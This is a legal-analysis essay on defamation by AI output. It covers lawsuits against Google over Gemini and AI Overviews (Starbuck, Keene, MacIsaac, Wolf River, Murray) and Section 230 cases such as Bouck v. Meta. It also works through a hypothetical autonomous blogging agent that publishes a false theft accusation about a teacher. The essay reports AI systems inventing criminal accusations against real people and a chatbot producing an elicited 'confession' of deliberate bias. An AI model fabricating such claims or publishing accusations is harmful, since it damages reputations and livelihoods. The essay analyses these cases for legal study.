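One allegation is that Google caused the false statements on purpose. In September 2025, in response to a user's prompt, Gemini generated text saying that its false statements were not just a bug and resulted from a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives disagreed with. It later generated the claim that Google wanted to silence a critic of its censorship policies.

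Google argued that somebody had manipulated Gemini into describing its design this way. Adams would not assume so because, she wrote, nobody fully understands what these systems can do. She could not rule out that Gemini was able to examine its own design and had reported it accurately. She called the theory "sensational" but let it stand until the parties had exchanged evidence. Calvert (2026) uses the same word for it in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*.

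Eugene Volokh thinks other parts of the case might succeed, but he dismisses the chatbots' confessions as "red herrings" that are neither admissions by Google nor evidence of the facts (*Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2025). He is surely right, and the best support for his view is in Starbuck's own complaint. Starbuck's lawyers say that in 2023 Bard produced a false statement that Google had acknowledged its error and apologised to him. On another occasion, Gemma withdrew a story about sexual abuse and, in the same answer, replaced it with one about exploiting workers.

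A model's answer about itself also depends on what the user typed, and a leading question can easily produce a confession. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) raised the question of how prompts should be used as evidence in the Meta case. The full conversation would show whether Gemini or the person questioning it first made the accusation of bias. If courts accepted a chatbot's confession as evidence against its developer, they would have trouble rejecting a chatbot's denial, which any developer could train it to give.

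The conversations may still be useful. Starbuck's lawyers say that other companies' chatbots, when asked, confirmed that the accusations were false and refused to repeat them. If that is true, it is evidence of what a careful developer could have done in 2025, a kind of comparison Walters never offered.

### Keene and the AI Overviews

James Keene's case is less dramatic than Starbuck's but probably stronger on its facts. Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiring to distribute drugs and received a ten-year sentence. In exchange for a pardon, he worked undercover in prison for the FBI, gathering evidence against Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Keene's conviction was later expunged. Apple TV made a series, *Black Bird*, from his memoir.

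Keene alleges that in May and June 2025, people who searched for "Jimmy Keene net worth" or "Is Jimmy Keene still alive" saw false AI Overviews. One described him as "serving a life sentence without parole for the murders of three women". Each overview linked to a Wikipedia page that contained none of the false claims. Google seems to have confused him with the man he informed on. Keene complained on 27 May, 31 May and after 27 June, and he says Google apologised each time and blamed an error by its AI.

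Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago ruled on Google's motion to dismiss on 14 September 2026. He let the claims over three of the four overviews continue, but not the claim over the one that said Keene had a conviction for drug trafficking, which is not far from the truth. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

As in Delaware, Google pointed to its disclaimers. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) reports that the company's January 2026 brief argued that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews stated facts, because of the disclaimers. Durkin has set that argument aside for now because the parties disagree about whether a disclaimer appeared at all. Keene's lawyer had run test searches and found none.

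Google also argued that a reader could click through to Wikipedia and discover the mistake. Durkin was not persuaded, because he thought a citation makes a summary look more reliable, so the reader sees no need for further research. Browsing records collected by Pew support his view, since people hardly ever clicked on a cited source. Durkin also rejected the comparison with *Walters*. Riehl had used a chatbot for work and had seen many signs that something was wrong, whereas someone who types a name into Google wants facts, and Google advertises search as a way to reach "relevant and reliable information".

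This ruling is more useful to other plaintiffs than the Delaware one because Durkin applied the stricter federal standard, and his reasoning about ordinary searchers does not depend on anything specific to Keene. That reasoning would apply almost directly to a head teacher who searched for Calder and read an overview about the trip fund. The ruling establishes only that a reasonable reader could have taken the overviews as fact if events happened as Keene alleges, not that the overviews defamed Keene.

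The amended complaint of 14 October 2026 relies even more on the warnings. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), Keene alleges new false overviews as late as September 2026. He says an overview on 15 June 2026 again described him as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. It repeated one of the original four claims word for word, about a year after Google had apologised. Newer overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". He says he never sold guns. The "kingpin" claim will be harder for him to challenge, because it exaggerates something he did do.

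Keene is a public figure on a limited range of issues, so he too must prove actual malice. The complaint is carelessly drafted in places. Its first page puts the amount in dispute at $2.5 million, but it later demands "$250.000.000", with full stops instead of commas. He will need to support the dates with the screenshots. Google had not yet answered when the amended complaint appeared in mid-October.

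### Why notice might prove recklessness

According to the law firm Crowell, defence lawyers argue against all such claims that hallucinations do not result from human choice and so cannot meet the actual malice standard. That works reasonably well for the first time a model invents a story. Volokh answers that once someone at the company knows its product is spreading a particular falsehood and the company carries on, there is a human decision to examine. He writes that if Starbuck can prove that Google's executives and lawyers knew this, it "might be seen as enough" to show actual malice by the company.

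A letter of complaint does not by itself give a publisher knowledge that a statement is false. People often deny true accusations, and in *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989) the Supreme Court repeated that a publisher need not accept a denial, however forceful. But a newspaper can weigh a denial against its own reporting. Google could weigh Starbuck's denial only against articles that do not exist, and an employee could have found that out in minutes. In Keene's case the Wikipedia page was one click away, and Google had apparently already agreed that he was right. The Court in *Harte-Hanks* also upheld a finding of actual malice against a newspaper that had deliberately avoided learning the truth. A developer that received proof and chose not to look at it would be in a similar position.

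A more technical objection is that a model composes each answer afresh and does not store a sentence that somebody can delete, so a warning about one answer may be little help with the next. In Starbuck's list, the supposed victims, dates and crimes keep changing. It makes more sense to treat a warning as covering an accusation, however it is worded. A developer that knows a man was not at the Capitol riot knows that every version of the claim is false. On that view, the four riot statements are the most promising part of Starbuck's case, provided the letters mentioned the riot. The claim about Keene's life sentence is more promising still, because it is narrow and Google allegedly had three complaints about it. But a developer cannot be said to know, from a letter about one crime, that the next crime its model invents is false too. A pattern of inventions about the same person should make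 it suspicious, but whether that suspicion amounts to recklessness is an open question.

Blocking the statement is also difficult. A filter on a person's name is crude, like the one ChatGPT used in 2024, and a filter on one accusation will miss some paraphrases. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how it could have fixed the problem. Adams held that Starbuck did not have to do so yet, though he would probably need an expert on it at trial. But actual malice depends on what people at the company knew and chose, so an imperfect filter should not make a developer liable if its staff made an honest attempt. A letter that nobody acted on would be the damaging evidence. AI Overviews seem easier to fix than a chatbot, because Google could check a claim about a life sentence against the page the summary cites, or show no summary for that search.

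Google has also argued, in a motion quoted by Mind Matters (2025), that Starbuck "himself elicited at least some" of the statements. Google has a point, because answers that only Starbuck saw do not count as published. The Mind Matters columnist mocks the argument as blaming the victim for asking the wrong question. Volokh adds that readers who already knew about the hallucinations and were investigating them would not count for much either. Notice therefore helps only if an ordinary reader sees the false claim afterwards, and the people most likely to be watching for it are the plaintiff and his lawyers. Starbuck's complaint attributes one set of answers, from 15 August, to a third party's queries but does not identify the third party. Keene's amended complaint names people who he says saw the results.

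### Using notice against an agent

Neither case involves an agent that published on its own, so applying them to autonomous agents is an inference. Someone like Calder can win by proving negligence, but a warning would still be worth sending because it could help her prove actual malice, which would let her seek presumed and punitive damages in states that allow them. She could attach a letter from her old school confirming why she left, which would be much harder to dismiss than a bare denial.

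The "brought home" rule is easier to satisfy when the defendant is one man with a blog, because if he has read the letter, the person who knows is also the person who can delete the post. It is harder to satisfy when the operator lets the agent handle his email. Calder's warning might then get an automatic reply without any human seeing it, and the operator could truthfully say that he knew nothing. A court could treat that arrangement as deliberate avoidance of the truth, as in *Harte-Hanks*, but it would have to find that he set it up to avoid complaints and not just to save time. Calder would do better to send her letter by post as well.

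## Plaintiffs who can point to lost work: Ashley MacIsaac and Wolf River Electric

Starbuck's lawyers will eventually have to name the people who read Google's false statements about him. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac could name someone who had read false statements about him from the start, because that person had just cancelled his concert.

MacIsaac, a three-time Juno Award winner, was booked to perform on 19 December 2025 for the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community north of Halifax, Nova Scotia. According to The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025), the First Nation called off the show after confronting him with an AI Overview that identified him as a sex offender. In Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, MacIsaac quotes the chief's message: "We can't have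 you in our community due to your past criminal convictions". Godin reported in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation* that the information was about another man, from Newfoundland.

The First Nation publicly apologised to him. In February 2026 he sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court. The false convictions listed in his claim include sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, according to a Canadian Press story carried by the radio station CKOM. He wants C$1.5 million, which Newswav says is split equally among general, aggravated and punitive damages. His filing alleges that Google has not admitted responsibility or apologised, according to Particle.news' *Ashley MacIsaac Sues Google Over AI Summary*. No court had tested his allegations when the lawsuit became news in May, and there appears to have been no ruling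 by early December 2026.

The chief's message is very good evidence because the person who made the decision gave the reason for the cancellation in writing. The apology supports it, since it implies that those who apologised had believed the story. MacIsaac may not need evidence this strong. Canadian law presumes that a defamatory statement is false and that it caused damage, and the Supreme Court of Canada refused to adopt the actual malice rule in *Hill v. Church of Scientology* (1995). His fame therefore matters much less than it would in the United States. Oddly, the reported sums include no separate figure for the fee he lost.

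### A lawsuit that never happened

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, has lost many more bookings than MacIsaac, if its account is right. Four friends founded the company in 2014, and it became the largest solar contractor in the state. Late in 2024 its sales staff noticed more cancellations than usual. When asked why, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled with the state attorney general over deceptive sales practices, according to The Star's *Who pays when AI is wrong?* (2025), a reprinted New York Times report. The attorney general has never sued Wolf River.

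According to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the company made the discovery on 2 September 2024. An AI Overview described it as "currently facing a lawsuit from the Minnesota Attorney General" and cited four sources. Two of them, a press release from the attorney general and a local news article, concerned a real 2022 lawsuit against other solar businesses and don't mention Wolf River. The others were a customer review and a newspaper article about hidden fees. According to the company's lawyers, neither mentions such a lawsuit or supports the claim that Wolf River misled customers about cost savings.

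The story varied between searches. One version dated the lawsuit to 2022, another dated it to March 2024, and a third added a claim that court judgments had returned more than $300,000 to consumers. Google's autocomplete also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to people who had typed only the company's name. Other overviews accused four of the company's executives by name, and some told readers how to complain to the attorney general, which the company alleges several customers did.

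Wolf River sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025. Google moved the case to federal court in June, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the 30 days began when Google received the complaint, which came with a letter putting Wolf River's losses at $24.7 million. That was far above the $75,000 threshold for federal court, so Google should have known at once that it could move the case. The case still appears to be in state court, with no published ruling on whether Google defamed anyone.

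### What the cancelled contracts prove

Wolf River needed a record of what the overview said. It listed the web addresses of the searches, but opening them runs the searches again and may produce different answers, so it also attached printouts. Its most useful copy is a screenshot that a customer sent to a sales representative on 5 March 2025, because it shows what a buyer saw while deciding whether to buy.

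The company then had to connect the words to lost sales. Its amended complaint describes four such losses from March 2025:

- On 3 March a customer cancelled a $39,680 solar system and mentioned lawsuits that came up when he "Googled" the company.
- On 4 March a prospective customer turned down a $26,400 proposal after reading online that the attorney general was suing.
- On 5 March a customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of what Google displayed, even though the chief executive had explained that it was false.
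- On 11 March a non-profit organisation withdrew from two projects worth about $174,000, citing "several lawsuits in the last year" with the attorney general's office.

The $150,000 contract is the strongest of these, because the customer named Google and gave the false story as the reason. The largest loss is the hardest to tie to Google, since the non-profit apparently didn't say where it had heard about the lawsuits. A US court will usually admit what a departing customer said as evidence of why they left, but not as proof that they had read a particular page. Wolf River will probably need the customers themselves to testify to that.

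Because the story was invented, its source is easier to trace. If only Google's software was claiming that the attorney general had sued Wolf River, anyone who repeated the claim probably got it from there, directly or indirectly. This gets harder to show as copies spread. Wolf River found a Reddit user repeating the claim in February 2025, and its chief executive, Vladimir Marchenko, told the New York Times that competitors were using it in sales meetings. US law generally holds the original publisher responsible for repetition it should have expected, and MacIsaac's claim relies on a similar idea. But Google can reply that some customers had confused Wolf River with the companies in the real lawsuits, or had left for some other reason.

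The four losses come to about $390,000, compared with the $24.7 million claimed in the letter for 2024 alone. It would take about 165 cancellations the size of the $150,000 contract to reach that figure. All four losses also date from 2025, so none falls in the year the letter covers. In June 2025 the company raised its estimate of total damages to between $110 million and $210 million. The complaint seeks only "in excess of $50,000" on each count, but Minnesota's procedural rules require plaintiffs to plead large claims that way.

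The price of a cancelled contract also overstates the loss. Courts award lost profit, not lost revenue, and Wolf River never had to buy the 104 solar panels and 104 inverters for the $150,000 job. At an assumed profit margin of 20%, its loss on that job is $30,000. The company can try to prove other losses by comparing its sales before and after the overviews appeared, or with those of similar contractors. It can also ask for Google's records of how often the false text appeared. Bloomberg Government lists the secrecy of such records as an obstacle for plaintiffs. The records might also show that very few people saw the text.

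### Why negligence may be enough

Volokh thinks the case is considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears to be a private figure with evidence of financial loss. Under *Gertz*, private plaintiffs can win by proving negligence, partly because they can rarely correct a lie in public. Wolf River's chief executive told the $150,000 customer the truth, but the customer still left.

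Wolf River also has a better argument about carelessness than Walters had. Google's software produced an accusation against the company and cited a press release that does not contain Wolf River's name, an error a program could check for in a fraction of a second. The company tried Google's correction tools before it sued. Google told the New York Times that it had "acted quickly to fix it", yet a search in November 2025, eight months into the lawsuit, still returned the claim. The only disclaimer described generative AI as "experimental" and appeared after the reader clicked "Show more".

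Minnesota law may make Wolf River's case harder, though. In *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star and Tribune* (1985), the state's Supreme Court let a private individual sue a newspaper on proof of negligence, but required companies to prove actual malice against media defendants when the subject was of legitimate public interest. A state lawsuit over consumer fraud would clearly qualify. It is an open question whether Google counts as a media defendant when its software writes the text. If it does, Wolf River would have to rely on its warnings to Google to prove actual malice, much as Starbuck and Keene do. The executives who are also suing would not face this rule, but the company lost most of the money.

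### A private individual in Utah

Murray, a Utah man, is suing Google's parent company, Alphabet, over AI Overviews that allegedly accused him of sex crimes. Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?*, a repost of a Volokh article, quotes his complaint. He alleges that the accusations appeared only in the overviews. The defendants moved the case to federal court in May 2026, and no ruling appears to have followed.

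Murray says strangers have questioned him in shops and petrol stations about "charges", and that his partner's family confronted him. He says people he had hired to clean his home stopped coming after their mother heard the story, and that she called him a sex offender and admitted spreading the claim around town. He also alleges lost clients, cancelled contracts and a growing threat of bankruptcy. These are still allegations, but if they are true, he can probably prove harm to his reputation more easily than Wolf River can.

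Murray would have more trouble proving financial loss. The mother's testimony would be strong evidence that somebody believed the story, but losing a cleaner costs him almost nothing. The lost clients are worth far more, but the quoted passage doesn't name any of them. He would need at least one client willing to testify about what they read and why they left. Some may be embarrassed that they believed the story, and others may not want to take sides in a lawsuit.

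### What a witness is worth

All three cases concern search summaries. No court appears to have ruled on work lost because of a post by an autonomous agent, so applying these cases to Ruth Calder, the invented teacher, is an inference. But the question about the witness would be much the same.

For illustration, suppose Calder applies to a school that would pay her $12,000 a year more than she earns now. The head teacher reads the theft story and rejects her, and two years later she finds a job that pays as much as the school's. She has lost $24,000 in pay.

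Suppose the head teacher testifies that Calder was the first choice until that search. A jury that finds the operator negligent could award the $24,000 and might add $20,000 for distress and damage to her standing. A lawyer working for a third of the award would take about $14,700 of the $44,000, and experts and depositions might cost another $12,000, leaving Calder a little over $17,000.

If the school had instead sent her a standard rejection letter, she would have lost just as much but couldn't prove any of the lost pay. A jury might give her $5,000 for distress, though in some states she would get nothing, because they first require proof of harm to reputation. After the lawyer's third and the same $12,000 in expenses, suing would leave her almost $8,700 worse off. Presumed damages are meant for this situation, but she would usually need to prove actual malice to get them.

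Calder could not prove a lost job with statistics either. The low estimate from the hiring experiments was that about one employer in ten searches for an applicant's name. If she applied to 20 schools and every search turned up the post, the chance that at least one school saw it would be about 88%. But a civil court would normally require her to show that the post more likely than not caused her to lose a particular job, and the chance that any given school even searched for her name is only 10%.

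### Finding out, and paying for the case

MacIsaac knows why he lost the concert because the chief answered him, and Wolf River learned why customers were leaving because its sales staff pressed them. Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster who is suing Microsoft over a false article that a news site produced with a chatbot, learned of it when people contacted him about the allegations. A teacher or tenant rarely finds out in these ways. An employer with 40 applicants has no reason to explain each rejection, and a landlord gains nothing by admitting to having acted on a rumour.

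US law does require an explanation in one similar situation. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an employer who plans to reject someone because of a report from a background-check company must first give the applicant a copy. A landlord who turns someone down because of such a report must tell them so. Neither duty applies when the employer or landlord only searches for the person's name on Google, although an AI Overview can contain the same kind of accusation with far less checking. Calder can still ask the school for its reasons, preferably soon and in writing, but the school doesn't have to answer.

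Even a plaintiff who knows the reason for a loss has to pay for the case. Wolf River has an outside law firm and its own general counsel, who signed the first court papers, and the two sides still spent seven months settling which court should hear the case. MacIsaac told CBC News that law firms across Canada had asked about taking his case for free (Slashdot, *Google's 'AI Overview' Wrongly Accused a Musician of Being a Sex Offender*). Few firms would make that offer to an unknown teacher with a $24,000 loss. In many US states, she would also risk paying the other side's legal fees if a judge dismissed the case early under a law designed to protect speech from weak lawsuits.

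A plaintiff may not get a public hearing. Jeffery Battle, a technologist, sued Microsoft for $25 million after its Bing search engine confused him with a convicted terrorist named Jeffrey Battle. The court sent the dispute to private arbitration, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Companies usually require arbitration through their terms of use, so a plaintiff with an account with the developer may already have agreed to it. An operator who runs a blog probably has no such agreement with the people his agent writes about.

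These obstacles probably help explain why there are so few lawsuits. Volokh had counted only nine US claims over AI output by mid-June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, told the New York Times that she expects companies to settle any case in which they look vulnerable. Calder might get a settlement offer with the head teacher's testimony, but the other side would have little reason to make one if Calder had only a rejection letter.

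## Section 230 and text written by a machine: from Zeran to Bouck v. Meta

Ruth Calder may want the post about the trip fund deleted more than she wants a settlement. The host could delete it in seconds. In the United States, though, Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996, probably prevents her from forcing the host to do so or suing it for refusing.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), courts may not treat a provider or user of an online service "as the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" that appears online. Defamation is a claim against publishers, so the statute usually bars such suits against a website over words that someone else supplied, but it does not protect whoever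 supplied them.

The words "in part" matter a great deal for AI because two parties can both be responsible for the same text, and neither can then claim immunity by attributing it to the other.

### Why complaining to the host changes nothing

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, somebody posted an advertisement on an AOL bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with the post. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from it. He called AOL the same day, and an employee promised to remove the post but would not publish a retraction. More posts followed, and by 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. An Oklahoma City radio announcer later gave out his number.

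Nobody had identified the poster, and Zeran sued AOL. He argued that AOL was at least a distributor, like a bookshop, which can be liable once it knows what is in a book. Judge Wilkinson, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected this argument in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). He held that a distributor is one kind of publisher, so the statute covers it too. He reasoned that a host that receives a complaint must decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, and that those are a publisher's decisions.

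The tavern case, *Hellar v. Bianco*, shows how much Section 230 changed. Zeran made much the same claim, that AOL had left the words up after he called. Wilkinson agreed that failing to remove a defamatory statement counts as publication, but the statute forbids courts to hold an online service liable for publishing someone else's words.

Wilkinson's reasons were practical. If a complaint could make a host liable, the host would have to investigate each one quickly and make a legal judgement. Since it could be sued for keeping a post but not for removing it, it would tend to delete any post that drew an objection. Complaints would also give people a "no-cost means to create the basis for future lawsuits". Agents strengthen this worry, because one person can now use them to send a thousand false complaints with very little effort. That person can publish a thousand false accusations just as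 easily, which Wilkinson had no reason to consider in 1997.

A warning might help prove that Google was reckless about its own AI Overviews, but it has no legal effect on a host that only stores someone else's post.

### Helping to write the unlawful part

A service loses its Section 230 protection if it helps create what makes the content unlawful. The main test comes from *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com matched people who wanted to share a home. It required subscribers to state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, mostly by choosing from set answers. Housing groups argued that this was illegal discrimination.

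The court held that a service has no immunity if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". Roommates.com had written the questions and the possible answers, so it had no immunity for them. It remained immune for what subscribers chose to write in a blank box.

One of the court's examples closely fits AI summaries. A website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its immunity. But if the message says that a man did not steal some artwork and the website deletes the word "not", the website loses its immunity because it has created the libel. A language model can make the same kind of change when it shortens a page, even if nobody intends it.

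A defendant can lose immunity and still win the case. Four years after ruling against Roommates.com on immunity, the Ninth Circuit decided that the company had not broken the housing laws.

### Meta's advertising tools

*Bouck v. Meta* applied this test to generative AI in a case about fraud rather than defamation. The plaintiffs are investors who say they saw Facebook and Instagram advertisements in which well-known people from finance seemed to recommend stock-tip groups. The advertisements led to WhatsApp chats where fraudsters urged the investors to buy shares in a small Chinese education company while accomplices sold theirs. In January 2025 the share price fell from $7.90 to 15 cents. The investors say they lost more than $300 million.

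Some of Meta's advertising tools choose a layout or combine images and text that the advertiser has uploaded. Another, Advantage+ Creative, uses generative AI to produce new text and images. The investors say the fraudsters used these tools to make at least 86 versions of advertisements featuring Savita Subramanian, a Bank of America strategist who apparently had no connection with them.

On 24 March 2026 Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss *Bouck v. Meta* under Section 230. *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), on The Volokh Conspiracy, quotes the ruling at length, including its account of an experiment by a Reuters journalist. He asked Meta's Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement aimed at people interested in earning 10% a week. The tool used his words and added new ones, promising "steady weekly income with our proven system". Seeborg accepted that Meta's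 tools would not have produced such language without the fraudsters' prompts, but he wrote that it was "still the creation of Meta".

On the same day, Seeborg ruled the other way in *Suddeth v. Meta*. Those plaintiffs are closer to Calder's position, because they are the people whose names the fraudsters used. John Suddeth, an investment professional in Florida, appeared in advertisements that used his photograph and invented quotations. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's systems had spread the advertisements to the people most likely to respond, but not that its software had written anything. In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Class Action Complaint with Leave to Amend* (2026), Seeborg held that Section 230 protects this conduct because it only helped the fraudsters reach an audience. He gave the plaintiffs 21 days to amend their complaint.

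Suddeth and the others also argued that the false endorsements misused their names and faces. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, and some states treat a person's name as a kind of property. In the Ninth Circuit, the exception covers only federal intellectual property rights. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, held in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) that it also covers state rights. The difference probably matters little to Calder, since the blog did not use her name to sell anything.

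### How much weight Bouck can bear

The defendant has to prove a Section 230 defence. At the stage *Bouck* had reached, the investors needed only to allege facts that might defeat it. Seeborg did not find that Meta's AI wrote any of the advertisements the investors saw. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the ruling does not bind other courts and that the Ninth Circuit may never endorse it.

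It became weaker still on 11 June, when Seeborg dismissed the case. Meta argued that if it had helped make the false statements, the investors were really suing over misstatements that led them to buy shares. A 1998 federal statute bars large class actions of that kind under state law. Seeborg accepted this argument in the *Order Granting Defendant's Motion to Dismiss for Lack of Jurisdiction* (2026). The investors may try again under federal securities law, but a jury is unlikely to hear the facts about Advantage+ Creative in this case. If the court had no jurisdiction in June, it presumably had none in March either, which gives an opponent another reason to discount the earlier ruling.

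Goldman calls this pattern the "Ninth Circuit switcheroo", in which the argument that defeats Section 230 immunity also defeats the claim. Calder's claim doesn't involve securities law, but she could face a similar problem. To defeat immunity, she would stress that the developer's model composed the accusation without anyone's help, but she would then have to prove fault by showing that a person was careless about the accusation.

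Part of *Bouck* might help her with that. The investors also accused Meta of knowingly assisting a fraud, and Meta replied that it had not known what the advertisements said because software had reviewed them. Seeborg called this "confounding". He wrote that Meta had chosen to use software and could not plead ignorance "because it tasked some software program with doing the first pass". By the same reasoning, a warning from Calder would count as notice to an operator whose agent answers his email, even if no human opened it.

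This is probably too much to build on one passage. Seeborg thought the advertisements were so ridiculous that a glance would expose them, which is not true of a plausible story about a teacher. Rebecca Tushnet, a Harvard law professor, objects in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) that the ruling penalises a company for reviewing advertisements automatically instead of not at all. Goldman also complains that the judge hardly examined when a machine can be said to know something. The passage would help public figures even less, because they must prove actual malice.

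### Does a model only rearrange other people's text?

OpenAI's main brief against Walters and Google's motion against Starbuck both left out Section 230. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that he didn't think Section 230 was the right framework for tools like his. This doesn't prove that the defence would fail, because a company that expects to win on other grounds may prefer not to risk a ruling against the whole industry.

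The argument for immunity starts with the text of Section 230, which covers makers of software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or "organize, reorganize, or translate" it. That sounds quite like a description of a language model. Developers train models on text that other people wrote, and many chatbots now fetch web pages before they answer, so on this view a chatbot is a more elaborate search engine. Courts have also protected services that change the form of what they receive. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), a federal appeals court held that search companies were immune when they turned fraudulent locksmiths' details into map pins, some of them in the wrong place.

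The weakness of this argument is that the list of software functions only defines which services can qualify. A service that qualifies is still protected only for information that another provider supplied. When ChatGPT told Riehl that Walters had embezzled money, nobody had supplied that claim. The Wikipedia page that Google cited for Keene's life sentence did not mention a life sentence. Learning vocabulary from other people does not make a model's claims theirs, just as it doesn't for a newspaper columnist. At oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, and so has no protection. The Supreme Court then decided the case without interpreting Section 230.

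*Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Goldman's blog, offers a simple reading of *Bouck*, in which the statute protects text that a model copies word for word but not anything new. This rule is easy to apply but seems slightly too broad. A model that fixes the grammar of a libellous letter produces a new text but adds nothing that makes the letter libellous. Under *Roommates.com*, the developer should keep its immunity for the corrected letter.

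Faithful summaries are the hardest case for claimants, and Calder's is one of them. The head teacher's chatbot found the theft story on the blog and repeated it. The chatbot's developer can argue that the falsehood came entirely from another provider and that rewording it contributed nothing to the illegality. Section 230 could therefore protect a developer better when its chatbot repeats an agent's falsehood than when it invents one.

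Calder's best answer would be that the chatbot changed the claim. If the blog said that parents suspected her of stealing and the chatbot said that she stole, then dropping the doubt resembles dropping the word "not". She could also argue that people give a chatbot's answer more credit than an obscure blog, but a court might well see that as a difference in reach, which is protected under *Suddeth*. No court appears to have decided a case like hers.

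### The agent's developer, its operator and the search engine

Courts have not yet applied Section 230 to a post by an autonomous agent, so the analysis below extends existing cases by argument.

The developer of the model behind the school blog has a weaker claim to immunity than Meta had. Meta could say that fraudsters had asked for fraudulent advertisements. The operator in Calder's case asked only for posts about local schools, and the model supplied everything unlawful in the post about her. If he had instead typed in the theft story and told the agent to polish it, the unlawful content would have come from him, and the developer would have a reasonable claim to immunity. A developer that publishes a model for people to run on their own computers may also not be providing an online service, in which case the statute doesn't apply to it.

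The operator could claim immunity as a "user" of an online service, since Section 230 protects users as well as providers, and argue that the developer supplied the words. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who reposted someone else's article on internet newsgroups was immune as a user. The operator can't name the agent itself as the other provider, because the definition covers only a person or entity. He is also probably responsible "in part" for what the agent wrote, because he gave it its subject, its account and its permission to post. A judge would also notice that if the operator and the developer could each blame the other, neither would be liable for the post.

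He would have a much stronger defense if his agent had only copied the accusation from another site. A person who reposts an article is immune under *Barrett*, and there is no obvious reason to treat someone who reposts through software differently. Calder would then have to find the original author, which could be hard once a few hundred agents have copied from each other.

A search engine that shows the blog post in its ordinary results is almost certainly immune. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Colin O'Kroley sued Google over the preview text beneath a search result for his name. The page listed a series of court cases, and his came right after one about indecency with a child. Google's software joined fragments of the two entries with an ellipsis, which made it look as if he was connected with the crime. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because it had only displayed text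 from someone else's page.

An AI Overview could give the same false impression in a full sentence that Google's software wrote. Treating the two differently is odd for O'Kroley, whose reputation would suffer either way. It still seems a fair place to draw the line, since a company has far more control over sentences its own model writes than over whatever happens to be on a page.

### A judgment that the host can ignore

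The blog's host has the strongest protection because it did not write the post, choose its subject or run the agent. A plaintiff might argue that machine-written text has no human author and so does not come from "another information content provider", but the agent's operator opened the account and would probably count as one. If the agent had used a writing tool that the host supplied, the host's position would be closer to Meta's in *Bouck*.

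Calder might expect a judgment against the operator to solve this. Dawn Hassell, a San Francisco lawyer, expected the same when she sued a former client, Ava Bird, in 2013 over harsh Yelp reviews. Bird didn't respond, so Hassell won by default. The judge awarded her more than $557,000 and ordered both Bird and Yelp to remove the reviews, although Hassell had not sued Yelp and it had not taken part in the case.

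The California Supreme Court threw out the order against Yelp in *Hassell v. Bird* (2018), by four votes to three. According to the law firm Proskauer, Section 230 would probably have barred a lawsuit that named Yelp, and Hassell's lawyers had left the company out to avoid the statute. Three of the justices in the majority held that the statute did not allow this tactic. The fourth, Leondra Kruger, thought it unfair to bind a company that had had no chance to defend itself. Bird still had to obey the order against her. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2019.

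*Hassell* produced no majority on Section 230 because Kruger reasoned separately. But a federal appeals court in Chicago had reached a similar result without relying on the statute. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family had won an order against people who defamed them on a complaints website, and the site refused to delete the posts. The court held that the site did not have to delete them, because an injunction generally binds only the parties and those who actively help them disobey it, and leaving an old post up is not active help.

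This is the worst part of the law for someone attacked by an agent. Hassell at least knew who Bird was, and a court could punish Bird for leaving the reviews up. If the agent's operator is anonymous, as MJ Rathbun's still is, or has lost access to the account, a judgment against him may not get anything removed. European law protects hosts less and can make them liable if they know about illegal content and do nothing.

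Many hosts also have rules against harassment. Suddeth and the investors in *Bouck* both argued that Meta had broken a contract by running advertisements that its terms of service prohibited. Seeborg rejected the argument both times, because the terms imposed duties on users but did not commit Meta to any particular action.

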